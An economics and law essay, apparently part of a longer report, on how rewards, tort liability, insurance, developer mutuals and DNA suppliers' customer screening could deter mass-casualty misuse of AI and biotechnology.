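B = V / (1 + 1/ε)

where ε is the percentage increase in p when the reward rises by 1 per cent. They had stolen property in mind, but the formula also suits information about a plot. At $5 million a life, stopping a plot that would kill 1,000 people is worth $5 billion. Even if informants hardly respond to money, so that ε is only 0.01, the best reward is about $50 million.

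A reward for informing must exceed what the informant would lose by speaking, just as a reward for stolen goods must exceed what they are worth to the thief. A technician who suspects a colleague may want only enough to make up for the risk to his job, while an accomplice would also want immunity from prosecution, and a devoted member of a cult might refuse any sum.

Large rewards would also attract false reports. Landes and Posner note that an enforcer could invent a crime, frame an innocent person or talk someone into an offence. They expect the courts to limit this, because false cases are usually harder to prove and entrapment is a defence. But a plot that the police stop early leaves little evidence, so a false report would be harder to recognise. An offender might also arrange for a friend to turn him in and share the reward, which would undermine the punishment for an ordinary crime.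 The reward would still be worth paying to catch a real mass murderer, but people who never meant to kill anyone could stage plots to collect it.

Rewards are least effective against someone who works alone and tells nobody. But that person may still have to buy materials, and victims can sue the seller.

### Suing the supplier

Tort law lets people claim damages for wrongful harm, even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. The prospect of being sued can make a gatekeeper careful even when nothing would deter the attacker.

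Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would cause harm H. Society gains from the precaution if

c < Δp × H

But a firm with assets A cannot lose more than A, however much a court awards. It will take the precaution only if

c < Δp × min(A, H)

Suppose a firm with $50 billion in assets could take a precaution that lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the firm, because it can't lose more than its assets. If the precaution cost $200 million, the firm would refuse to pay for it. This is a simple version of the judgment-proof problem analysed by Shavell (1986).

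| Firm's assets | Most it would spend on the precaution |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion or more | $1 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 million |
| $1 billion | $1 million |
| $10 million | $10,000 |

*Value to the firm of a 0.1-point cut in the probability of a $1 trillion disaster*

Limited assets may also lead a firm into a business it should stay out of. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

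Shavell shows that a firm with limited assets has a stronger reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence, reasonable care frees it from liability altogether. Suppose the precaution in the example lowers the probability of disaster from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. It would reduce the firm's expected liability by $50 million under strict liability, but under negligence it would remove the entire expected liability of $250 million (0.5 per cent of $50 billion), so the firm would spend the $200 million. Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell what reasonable care is, which is difficult with a new technology.

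A firm could buy insurance for more than it owns, but it may not want to. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 judgment spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. This is one argument for compulsory insurance, which Shavell (2005) later examined.

### Causation and the attacker's own crime

Victims must also generally show that the harm would not have happened without the supplier's wrongdoing. This is hard if the attacker could have bought the same material elsewhere or found the same instructions in a textbook. It is harder still if the attacker used several suppliers and an AI model, and nobody can tell whose help the attack depended on.

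Even if the victims can show this, an American court may decide that the attacker's crime was an intervening act that relieves the supplier of responsibility, especially if the supplier could not have foreseen it. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a company that they said had made the bomb's ammonium nitrate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because it regarded the bombers' crime as the cause of the injuries. A company that already screens its customers for possible attackers would have more trouble arguing that an attack was unforeseeable.

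These obstacles weaken the incentive further. If the firm with $50 billion expected to lose only one such case in five, the precaution would be worth $10 million to it instead of $50 million.

### Moving hazardous work to small firms

A company can limit how much it can lose by leaving its most dangerous work to a small firm with few assets. Victims can then recover only what the small firm has.

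Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied whether liability for workplace diseases affected which American industries small firms entered. They focused on diseases that appear many years after exposure to a harmful substance, because the delay gives companies time to rearrange their assets before workers sue. Changes in the law in the early 1970s had sharply increased what employers might have to pay. The study used a regression analysis to compare small-firm entry across industries between 1967 and 1980, and measured danger by how often an industry's workers encountered known or suspected carcinogens. Small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a noticeably higher rate.

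That pattern fits the theory, but it does not show that large companies had handed the work to small firms. Hansmann and Kraakman noted in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb found more direct evidence in the same data in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*. Firms that faced such claims were less likely to keep all stages of production in one company.

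*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) offers another explanation. Bankruptcy spares small firms part of the cost of their accidents, so they can undercut large firms even if no large firm transfers any work. The paper also shows that liability should give large firms the advantage if doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit of output, with safety spending per unit unchanged. Large AI developers may have some advantage of this kind, because a developer can use one safeguard for all its customers.

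Van ’t Veld and colleagues also describe what happened when the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. Some large shippers transferred their oil to small ferry ships instead of bringing big tankers into American waters. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it reached them, for a fee of at least ten cents a barrel. Companies with only one ship owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers in the American trade in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. It is unclear how much of that increase came after the Act, which passed only a year before the second figure.

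Moving the work to small firms matters more when the danger is deliberate misuse. A small chemical firm that neglects safety mostly harms its own workers and neighbours. But if every other DNA supplier turns attackers away, they may go to a small one that neglects safety.

Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that liability may be a poor way to control hazards of this kind. Hansmann and Kraakman argued instead for reconsidering the law's protection of shareholders. They would make each shareholder responsible for unpaid damages in proportion to the shares they hold. If the firm with $50 billion owed $1 trillion, a pension fund with a thousandth of its shares would owe $950 million. The prospect of such a debt would give the fund a strong reason to ask about safety before investing. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledged that some shareholders would go bankrupt and that others might rearrange their property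 to avoid paying.

### Paying for a disaster before it happens

Some disasters would be too large for any firm, group of shareholders or insurer to pay for, and there might be no courts after the worst of them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of such a disaster in lawsuits over smaller harms that reveal that risk.

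*Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, begins with strict liability. Under negligence, victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and current law does not count deciding not to build the system as a precaution of this kind. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil compares AI development to blasting with dynamite. Shavell's analysis favours negligence for firms that cannot pay full damages, but that advantage disappears if nobody can prove negligence.

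Weil's other main change concerns punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Suppose the firm with $50 billion has an AI model with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $50 million. Suppose the model also has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a smaller incident with the same underlying cause. If a court added $9.5 billion in punitive damages for each smaller incident, the firm would expect to pay another $950 million a year, bringing its total to the full $1 billion. In a case of misuse, the smaller incident might be a poisoning in which the attacker got past the safeguards that are also meant to stop people making pathogens.

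The scheme depends on smaller incidents being much more common than disasters. If the chance of a smaller incident were only 1 per cent a year, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which the firm could not pay. Weil accepts that his framework would work poorly if disasters came without warning. Attacks with engineered viruses may come that way, since Righetti's central estimates imply only about one capable attempt a century.

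A company might also prevent small incidents and leave the large danger in place. For example, it could block questions about common poisons, because those lead to lawsuits, and neglect questions about viruses. Weil agrees that this is a serious problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. His formula would give heavy weight to how closely the two were linked. Judges would then have to estimate that link and the probability of something that has never happened. Specialists' forecasts of biological attacks differ by several orders of magnitude.

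One reader of Weil's summary suggested dividing liability among the company, its programmers and the operator. Weil replied that this would raise the maximum amount that could be paid by less than a factor of ten. Other readers worried that an AI disaster might move faster than the courts, or that a company capable of causing one might become too powerful to obey them. Weil would also require insurance, partly because an insurer may be more cautious than a developer who expects no warning incidents.

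The proposal would need a considerable change in American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that did not occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. Developers would also know in advance what they might owe under a statute, whereas a court can't rule until someone brings a case.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. His case is strong where the harm is large but developers could still pay for it. For mass-casualty misuse, it depends on whether enough smaller incidents would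 occur and whether courts could price them.

### Developer or user

In the autumn of 2026 the US government was relying heavily on liability to make AI safe. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks thought existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump also wanted the Justice Department to intervene if models got out of hand, which would add public enforcement to private lawsuits. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", and warned of unspecified consequences.

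Existing law may be too weak to support private enforcement. Legal experts doubted that cybersecurity and product liability laws would let the federal government hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do. Few precedents show how careful a developer must be or who pays when an agent causes damage. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

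If an airline's AI agent causes a loss, the airline and the developer can probably both pay damages, and both can take precautions. When someone misuses AI to cause mass casualties, the user is the attacker. If the law held only users responsible, the victims would have a claim against someone who was probably dead or penniless, and the developer would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

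## Insurers as inspectors of dangerous activities

A firm that fears lawsuits can buy liability insurance to pay the damages. The insurer then has a reason to find out how careful its client is, and it can act before anyone gets hurt. Insurers have done this for centuries. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first fire insurance mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), in a city of closely packed wooden houses. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the mutual encouraged people to build in brick, spread methods of fire prevention and improved firefighters' equipment.

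### How insurers influence their clients

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

An insurer can make the client pay the first part of any loss, inspect the site and require certain safety standards. It can refuse to pay a client who broke the conditions, and it can turn away anyone who seems too dangerous. It can also charge careless clients more. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 million. The insurer would have to charge at least $1 million a year. A safety valve that halved the risk would reduce the premium by about $500,000. The owner would have reason to pay $200,000 a year for the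 valve, even if he was sure an accident would never happen.

Refusing to insure a client works best when nobody can operate without insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of oil tankers. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance for spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from this insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted. Governments, though, had decided whom the insurers should refuse.

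Insurers do not always make their clients safer. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price, asked little of clients and often reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance further attacks. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complicated mortgage securities whose risks they could not judge, which made investors more willing to buy them.

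### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer must be able to estimate its losses and see whether clients take precautions. It also needs claims that are mostly independent, so that they don't all arrive at once, and enough capital to pay in a bad year. Insurance must be compulsory, or the most careless clients may go without it.

An insurer can predict its total losses more accurately when the risks it covers are independent. Suppose it covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a fire costing $200,000. If the fires are independent, the insurer expects 100 a year, with a standard deviation of about 10. It will hardly ever see more than 130, so $26 million will cover its losses in almost any year.

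Now suppose the houses are so close together that either all of them burn or none do, and the chance of a fire is still 1 per cent a year. The expected loss is still $20 million a year, but the insurer needs $2 billion available. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $100 million a year. The premium for each house rises from a little over $2,000 to about $12,000.

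Mass-casualty misuse is much more like the second case, and there is also no reliable estimate of its losses. Righetti's range for the yearly risk of a large engineered epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If the epidemic did $1 trillion of harm, the expected loss would be between $200 million and $14 billion a year. Holding enough capital to cover the full $1 trillion would cost another $50 billion a year at the same 5 per cent.

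No insurer has enough capital to cover a catastrophe as costly as COVID-19. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think private markets could manage catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone.

The other two conditions hold or fail depending on who buys the insurance. An attacker hides his preparations and will never ask an insurer to cover them. A gatekeeper's precautions are easier to check, since an inspector can place a suspicious order or try to get dangerous instructions out of an AI model. A government can also require gatekeepers to buy insurance. Insurance against misuse is therefore possible only through gatekeepers, and it can cover only a small part of the worst losses.

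### Fuel tanks that leak

American petrol stations keep fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into the water supply. Many owners are small businesses that would go bankrupt if they had to pay for a large cleanup. Federal rules require owners to show that they could pay, but many states set up public funds that satisfied this requirement and usually charged the same for a bad tank as for a good one.

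Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, compared compulsory insurance with fines and safety rules. Fines do little to deter judgment-proof owners, and regulators rarely have enough staff to check that every station follows safety rules. With compulsory insurance, regulators only have to check that each owner has a policy, because insurers have their own reason to check the tanks. They examined how federal and state programmes had developed and concluded that insurance had probably reduced leaks.

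A related paper, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* by Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), measured the effect by following individual stations over 14 years. In the 1990s Michigan closed its public fund to new leaks and owners had to turn to private insurers, while neighbouring states kept their funds. The study found that the change reduced leaks in Michigan by more than 20 per cent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them sooner.

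Something else could have changed in Michigan at the same time, but higher premiums should lead owners to replace risky tanks early, as they did. Conditions were also unusually good for insurance. Leaks were common enough to price, one station's leak did not cause another's, and insurers could easily find out how old a tank was. The savings work out to only about $130,000 per leak, and any insurer could afford a loss of that size.

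### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

A reactor accident is much rarer than a leaking tank and could cost many billions of dollars. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the electricity companies could pay, according to CSIS. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. The Act now divides the cost of an accident into layers:

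1. The owner of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay after the accident, at no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With about 95 reactors, this layer is worth some $15 billion.
3. The law caps total liability at the sum of those two layers, or about $15.5 billion. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent on the shared payments can raise this to a little over $16 billion.
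4. Above the cap, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it has not committed a fixed amount.

Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, which is consistent with the payment per reactor before the last inflation adjustment in 2023. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, private insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners would then pay $100 million for each of their reactors over about four years. Every owner therefore has a reason to care how other companies run their plants, and the industry has its own system of peer inspection.

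Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because a reactor's owner does not have to pay for damage above it. The cap's annual value per reactor is the annual probability of an accident that exceeds it, multiplied by the average damage above it. If that excess averaged $100 billion, the cap would be worth $10 million a year per reactor at a probability of one in 10,000, but only $100,000 at one in a million. There have been too few accidents to choose confidently between those probabilities.

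Published estimates of the subsidy differ by almost as much. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, valued it at about $22 million per reactor a year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, put it at about $600,000.

Trout and colleagues defend the scheme partly by arguing that it has earned the government a modest net income. This is weak evidence, because a promise to help after a disaster costs nothing until one happens. A better defence is that an owner could not pay for a huge accident even without a cap. If an owner has $5 billion in assets, the two layers give victims about three times what they could get by bankrupting it. The cap can still be a subsidy, but removing it would do little for victims if the shared payments disappeared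 too.

The Act covers sabotage as well as accidents, so insurers have some reason to ask about guards and fences. But insurers know where every reactor is, and an owner can't legally operate one without insurance.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before September 2001, most American commercial policies covered terrorism at no separate charge. Trout and colleagues put the losses from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism. Bank loans often required terrorism coverage, so major construction projects stopped when it disappeared. Airlines also needed the coverage to fly, and they could not operate until governments intervened.

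Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Under the Act's 2019 terms, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover. After a sufficiently large attack, each insurer pays its own losses up to a fifth of its previous year's premiums. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. Britain had taken a similar step in 1993, when the government helped to set up Pool Re, a mutual backed by public money, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers away.

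These backstops restored the supply of insurance, but it is less clear that they reduced the risk of attacks. The American government charges nothing in advance for its share. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An insurer can ask a client to put barriers around a building, but the attacker may then choose a different one.

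The backstop also did little to extend insurance to nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. The US Government Accountability Office (2008), in *Terrorism Insurance*, found that property insurers generally still tried to exclude them.

### The retreat from AI

In 2026 many American insurers moved to exclude AI from ordinary business insurance. More than 60 had applied to do so, and CSIS cites an April report that state commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of the requests. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional AI exclusions that took effect in January. Its forms underlie about 82 per cent of American property and casualty policies, according to a law firm cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged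 use" of AI. Some insurers may never use their exclusions; AIG got permission but had no plans to apply them.

CSIS explains the retreat with a standard list of nine tests for whether a risk is insurable. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged that generative AI clearly failed three of them. It failed the test for the size of the largest possible loss, because a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of clients at once. It failed another because insurers could not see how their clients used AI.

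Insurers also have little relevant history to learn from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) covers a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, which gives insurers some early data. But they can infer almost nothing about the chance of a biological attack from deepfakes and copyright disputes.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. A few specialist insurers already cover AI, but only up to $25 million or $50 million per client.

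CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulator of American AI use, because many businesses can't take on activities they can't insure. (Fathom, which funded the report, promotes licensed private verifiers of AI, and the report recommends them.) The argument is plausible for a hospital or a bank that uses AI, but weaker for the companies that build the most powerful models. OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, but both kept building models. If a developer can operate without insurance, an insurer that refuses to cover it gives up its influence over that developer.

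When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The filing also said the losses might be beyond insurers' expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026), and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies describe risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warnings are not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. However, the warning about insurance is consistent with the small amounts of cover that developers have been able to buy.

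### A mutual owned by AI developers

If outside insurers lack the money and knowledge to cover AI developers, the developers could insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research.

Kvist, Dattani and Trout all have a commercial interest in AI insurance through the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Kvist is its co-founder and chief executive, and Dattani belongs to the founding team, according to Fortune (2025). In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout disclosed a research fellowship at AIUC, but he had finished the research for the 2025 paper before joining. AIUC also led the work on *Underwriting the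 Agent Economy*, whose many co-authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the insurance industry dismissed that report's warnings as part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

Trout does not expect a mutual to form without a legal requirement. The 2025 paper recommends requiring only a few major developers to buy cover, and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive holds the developer's own money, so no outsider has a reason to inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives.

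Other proposals would have a similar effect. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make AI companies share any liability that one of them cannot pay, which might lead them to watch each other and form mutual insurers. Many of the largest American law firms already insure one another, although they compete for clients. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would combine compulsory private insurance with an industry pool and federal money for the largest losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens. Someone would still have to inspect the developers to price the bonds.

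### Whether a mutual would restrain its members

A mutual could give developers more reason to be careful or protect them from the consequences of carelessness, depending largely on whether it comes with a liability cap. Suppose five developers with $50 billion each form a mutual that pays up to $20 billion for a disaster, with each member contributing equally. One of them could take a precaution that lowers the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

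| Arrangement | Developer at fault pays | Other four pay | Value of the precaution to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mutual | $50 billion | nothing | $50 million |
| Mutual, no liability cap | $50 billion | $16 billion | $66 million |
| Mutual, liability capped at $20 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | $20 million |

*How a mutual changes the incentive to prevent a $1 trillion disaster*

Without a cap, the careless developer still loses everything, and the other four now have $16 billion at stake. With the cap, the developers as a group have less reason to take the precaution than if they had never formed a mutual. A law modeled on the Price-Anderson Act could therefore make large AI developers less careful unless the cap was higher than what each of them could pay alone. Even without a cap, a developer that caused $5 billion of damage would pay only $1 billion of it. The mutual would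 have to make up for this weaker incentive by inspecting its members and charging the careless ones more.

A mutual insurer would have only a few members, so it could inspect each one closely, and its members would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer could. But the members would control it, and they might all prefer cheap rules or write rules that only large companies could afford to follow. They would also be reluctant to show their secrets to inspectors who answered to their competitors.

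Trout and colleagues think mutuals have the best record of combining private oversight with lasting financial protection, and point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that insures American nuclear plants. That record is encouraging, but a federal regulator can also shut those plants down. An AI mutual could expel a dangerous member, but the member could keep operating without insurance unless the law forbade it.

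### Attackers who are nobody's client

Even a strict mutual insurer would have no contract with the people who might misuse its members' models. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse, and write that "insurance cannot replace law enforcement".

A mutual could still make attacks harder. It could require its members to test their safeguards against misuse, protect their models from theft, and warn each other about customers they had banned. It could charge a member more for releasing a model before those protections were ready. It might also pay for outbreak monitoring, since ending an epidemic sooner would reduce claims.

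The mutual's incentive to do any of this would depend on the law. If courts treated the attacker's crime as the only cause of the deaths, as one did after the Oklahoma City bombing, the members would owe no damages and the mutual would have no claims to pay. Its inspectors would then concentrate on accidents. To give them a reason to look for misuse risks, a legislature would have to hold developers liable for attacks that better safeguards would have stopped, and bar the mutual from excluding those attacks from its policies.

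An attacker could also use a model from a developer outside the mutual, perhaps in another country. If he used a member's model and aroused suspicion, the member could close his account and the mutual could alert the police, but neither could search his house.

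## Screening of customers by DNA suppliers

A company that sells synthetic DNA may receive an order from an attacker, whereas an insurer is unlikely to deal with one. In the 2000s, many of these companies began checking orders and customers for signs of misuse, long before any government required it. This screening is the most complete real example of private enforcement against mass-casualty misuse.

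### What the suppliers sell

DNA is a long molecule made of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, and the order of the bases carries an organism's genetic instructions. A researcher can order DNA with a chosen sequence of bases from a company, which makes it and ships it. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop medicines, crops and fuels, according to *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit. Synthetic DNA also helped them develop tests and vaccines quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

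The same product could help someone make a pathogen. In 2002, scientists in New York State showed that they could make infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without using any live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the industry and the American government responded over the next two decades. It also reports the sceptics' view that making a working pathogen takes practical skills that nobody can learn from written instructions, and that there are other ways to obtain one. Both points limit what screening can achieve, but an order for DNA still gives a company a chance to notice an attacker before anyone gets hurt.

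### How screening works

A supplier first uses software to compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and flag any close resemblance. Many flags are false alarms, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones. An expert therefore reviews each flagged order and decides whether to accept it, find out more about the customer or refuse it. As the price of DNA fell, suppliers found it harder to pay for the experts' time.

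Suppliers also check their customers. Under the main industry protocol, customers give their institution, address and contact details, and the supplier checks their names against government lists of people it may not sell to. Anyone who orders DNA from a regulated pathogen must explain what it is for. Suppliers that follow the protocol sell such DNA only to genuine laboratories in government, universities, companies or nonprofit institutes.

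If the supplier still has doubts, it can refuse the order and contact the FBI or another authority. It keeps its records for eight years. The US health department later recommended the same period because American prosecutors have eight years to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

### How the firms set their own standard

Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to screen orders, tested screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and other DNA makers feared that an ordinary order could involve them in a felony.

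In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered a very short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry and led to calls for regulation. That summer Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible rules before a disaster happened. They and the FBI worked out how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually stopped operating.

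The next attempt came from five German firms, which had founded their own association in 2007. They drafted a code under which software would compare every order with a public archive of all known sequences and a human expert would examine the results. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper alternative, in which software would compare orders with a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences and no expert would review the results. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was less effective than the screening many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within a few months.

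In November 2009 GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol closely resembled the German code, and both included review by human experts. The American government published voluntary guidance in 2010, but some people in the industry thought this was weaker than the standard they had already adopted.

The Consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the engineering biology group EBRC. To join, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but nobody tested it again.

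### Why customers might insist on strict screening

Screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can charge less. Von Engelhardt and Maurer's *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* offers an explanation of why a strict private standard could survive anyway. In their model, m suppliers sell DNA to companies that use it for research, such as drug makers. These customers choose a standard r for how strictly suppliers must screen, and then the market sets the price.

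A stricter standard lowers the probability of a disaster, ρ(r), though each further tightening helps less than the one before. The number of attackers stays the same however much DNA the industry sells. If a disaster would cause harm L, attackers choose suppliers at random and courts award full damages, each supplier's expected liability is

ρ(r)L / m

Suppliers pass on both this cost and the cost of screening in the price of DNA. Customers want the standard that makes DNA cheapest. That standard is also the best one for society, because the price includes the cost of all the harm that an attack might do.

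If courts make suppliers pay for less than the full harm of an attack, the cheapest DNA comes with weaker screening, and customers demand too little of it. Such underpayment is likely, since a supplier cannot pay more than it owns and a court may blame the attacker alone.

Customers have another reason to care, which is the fear of a backlash. After an attack, the government might ban synthetic DNA or regulate it so heavily that nobody could afford to use it. If τ(r) is the probability that the industry avoids this, a customer's expected profit is

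τ(r) × (expected earnings from new products − research costs)

Stricter screening raises τ, so customers will pay something for it, but they count only their own profits. Suppose synthetic DNA will bring $10 billion of benefits, of which $4 billion goes to drug companies as profit and the rest to their patients. A tighter standard that lowers the chance of losing the technology by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 million to society but only $4 million to the companies, so they would reject it if it cost $6 million.

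Von Engelhardt and Maurer conclude that fear of a backlash cannot replace full liability. The fear makes customers demand stricter screening, but the risk of a backlash raises the best standard for society by even more, because patients would also lose if the technology disappeared. The gap between the standard customers demand and the best one for society is smaller when companies have more market power and keep more of the benefit. The fear is still useful to anyone who mainly wants to prevent attacks, since it makes suppliers screen more strictly.

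Customers may also disagree. A large drug company often has more to lose from a backlash than a small one, so it may want a stricter standard. In the model, it can impose that standard on the whole industry through what von Engelhardt and Maurer call a "single homing clause", under which it buys only from suppliers that screen every customer strictly, including customers who would prefer not to pay for it. A supplier that breaks the rule loses all its large customers. Small companies can't make the opposite threat, because they buy too little to keep a supplier in business, so they end up buying from strict suppliers too. The US government used its purchasing power in a similar way to make at least one foreign manufacturer of centrifuges screen all its customers.

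The model also implies that established suppliers may propose a weak standard to keep newcomers out. Expected liability is a fixed cost that small suppliers find hard to bear, and strict screening reduces it. Von Engelhardt and Maurer therefore advise customers who cannot judge the standards themselves to pick the strictest one on offer, and say that the big drug companies did this in the standards war. However, their formal proof that weak standards can keep newcomers out is unfinished, and the result depends on liability being large. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, worry instead that strict rules will favour large suppliers, which can more easily afford to comply. This seems more likely where small suppliers have few assets to lose in court.

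It is also unclear how much customers influenced the outcome in 2009. Von Engelhardt and Maurer themselves say that idealistic executives drove the industry's work on standards. The history fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation in which some managers did what they thought was right and criticism embarrassed the rest.

### Where the conditions may fail

The single homing clause works only if a supplier that stops screening loses more business from large customers than it gains from small ones. Suppose large customers buy 90 per cent of all DNA, small ones buy the rest, and five suppliers each have 20 per cent of the market. A supplier that stopped screening would have at most 10 per cent of the market, even if it won every small customer, so it would lose at least half its sales.

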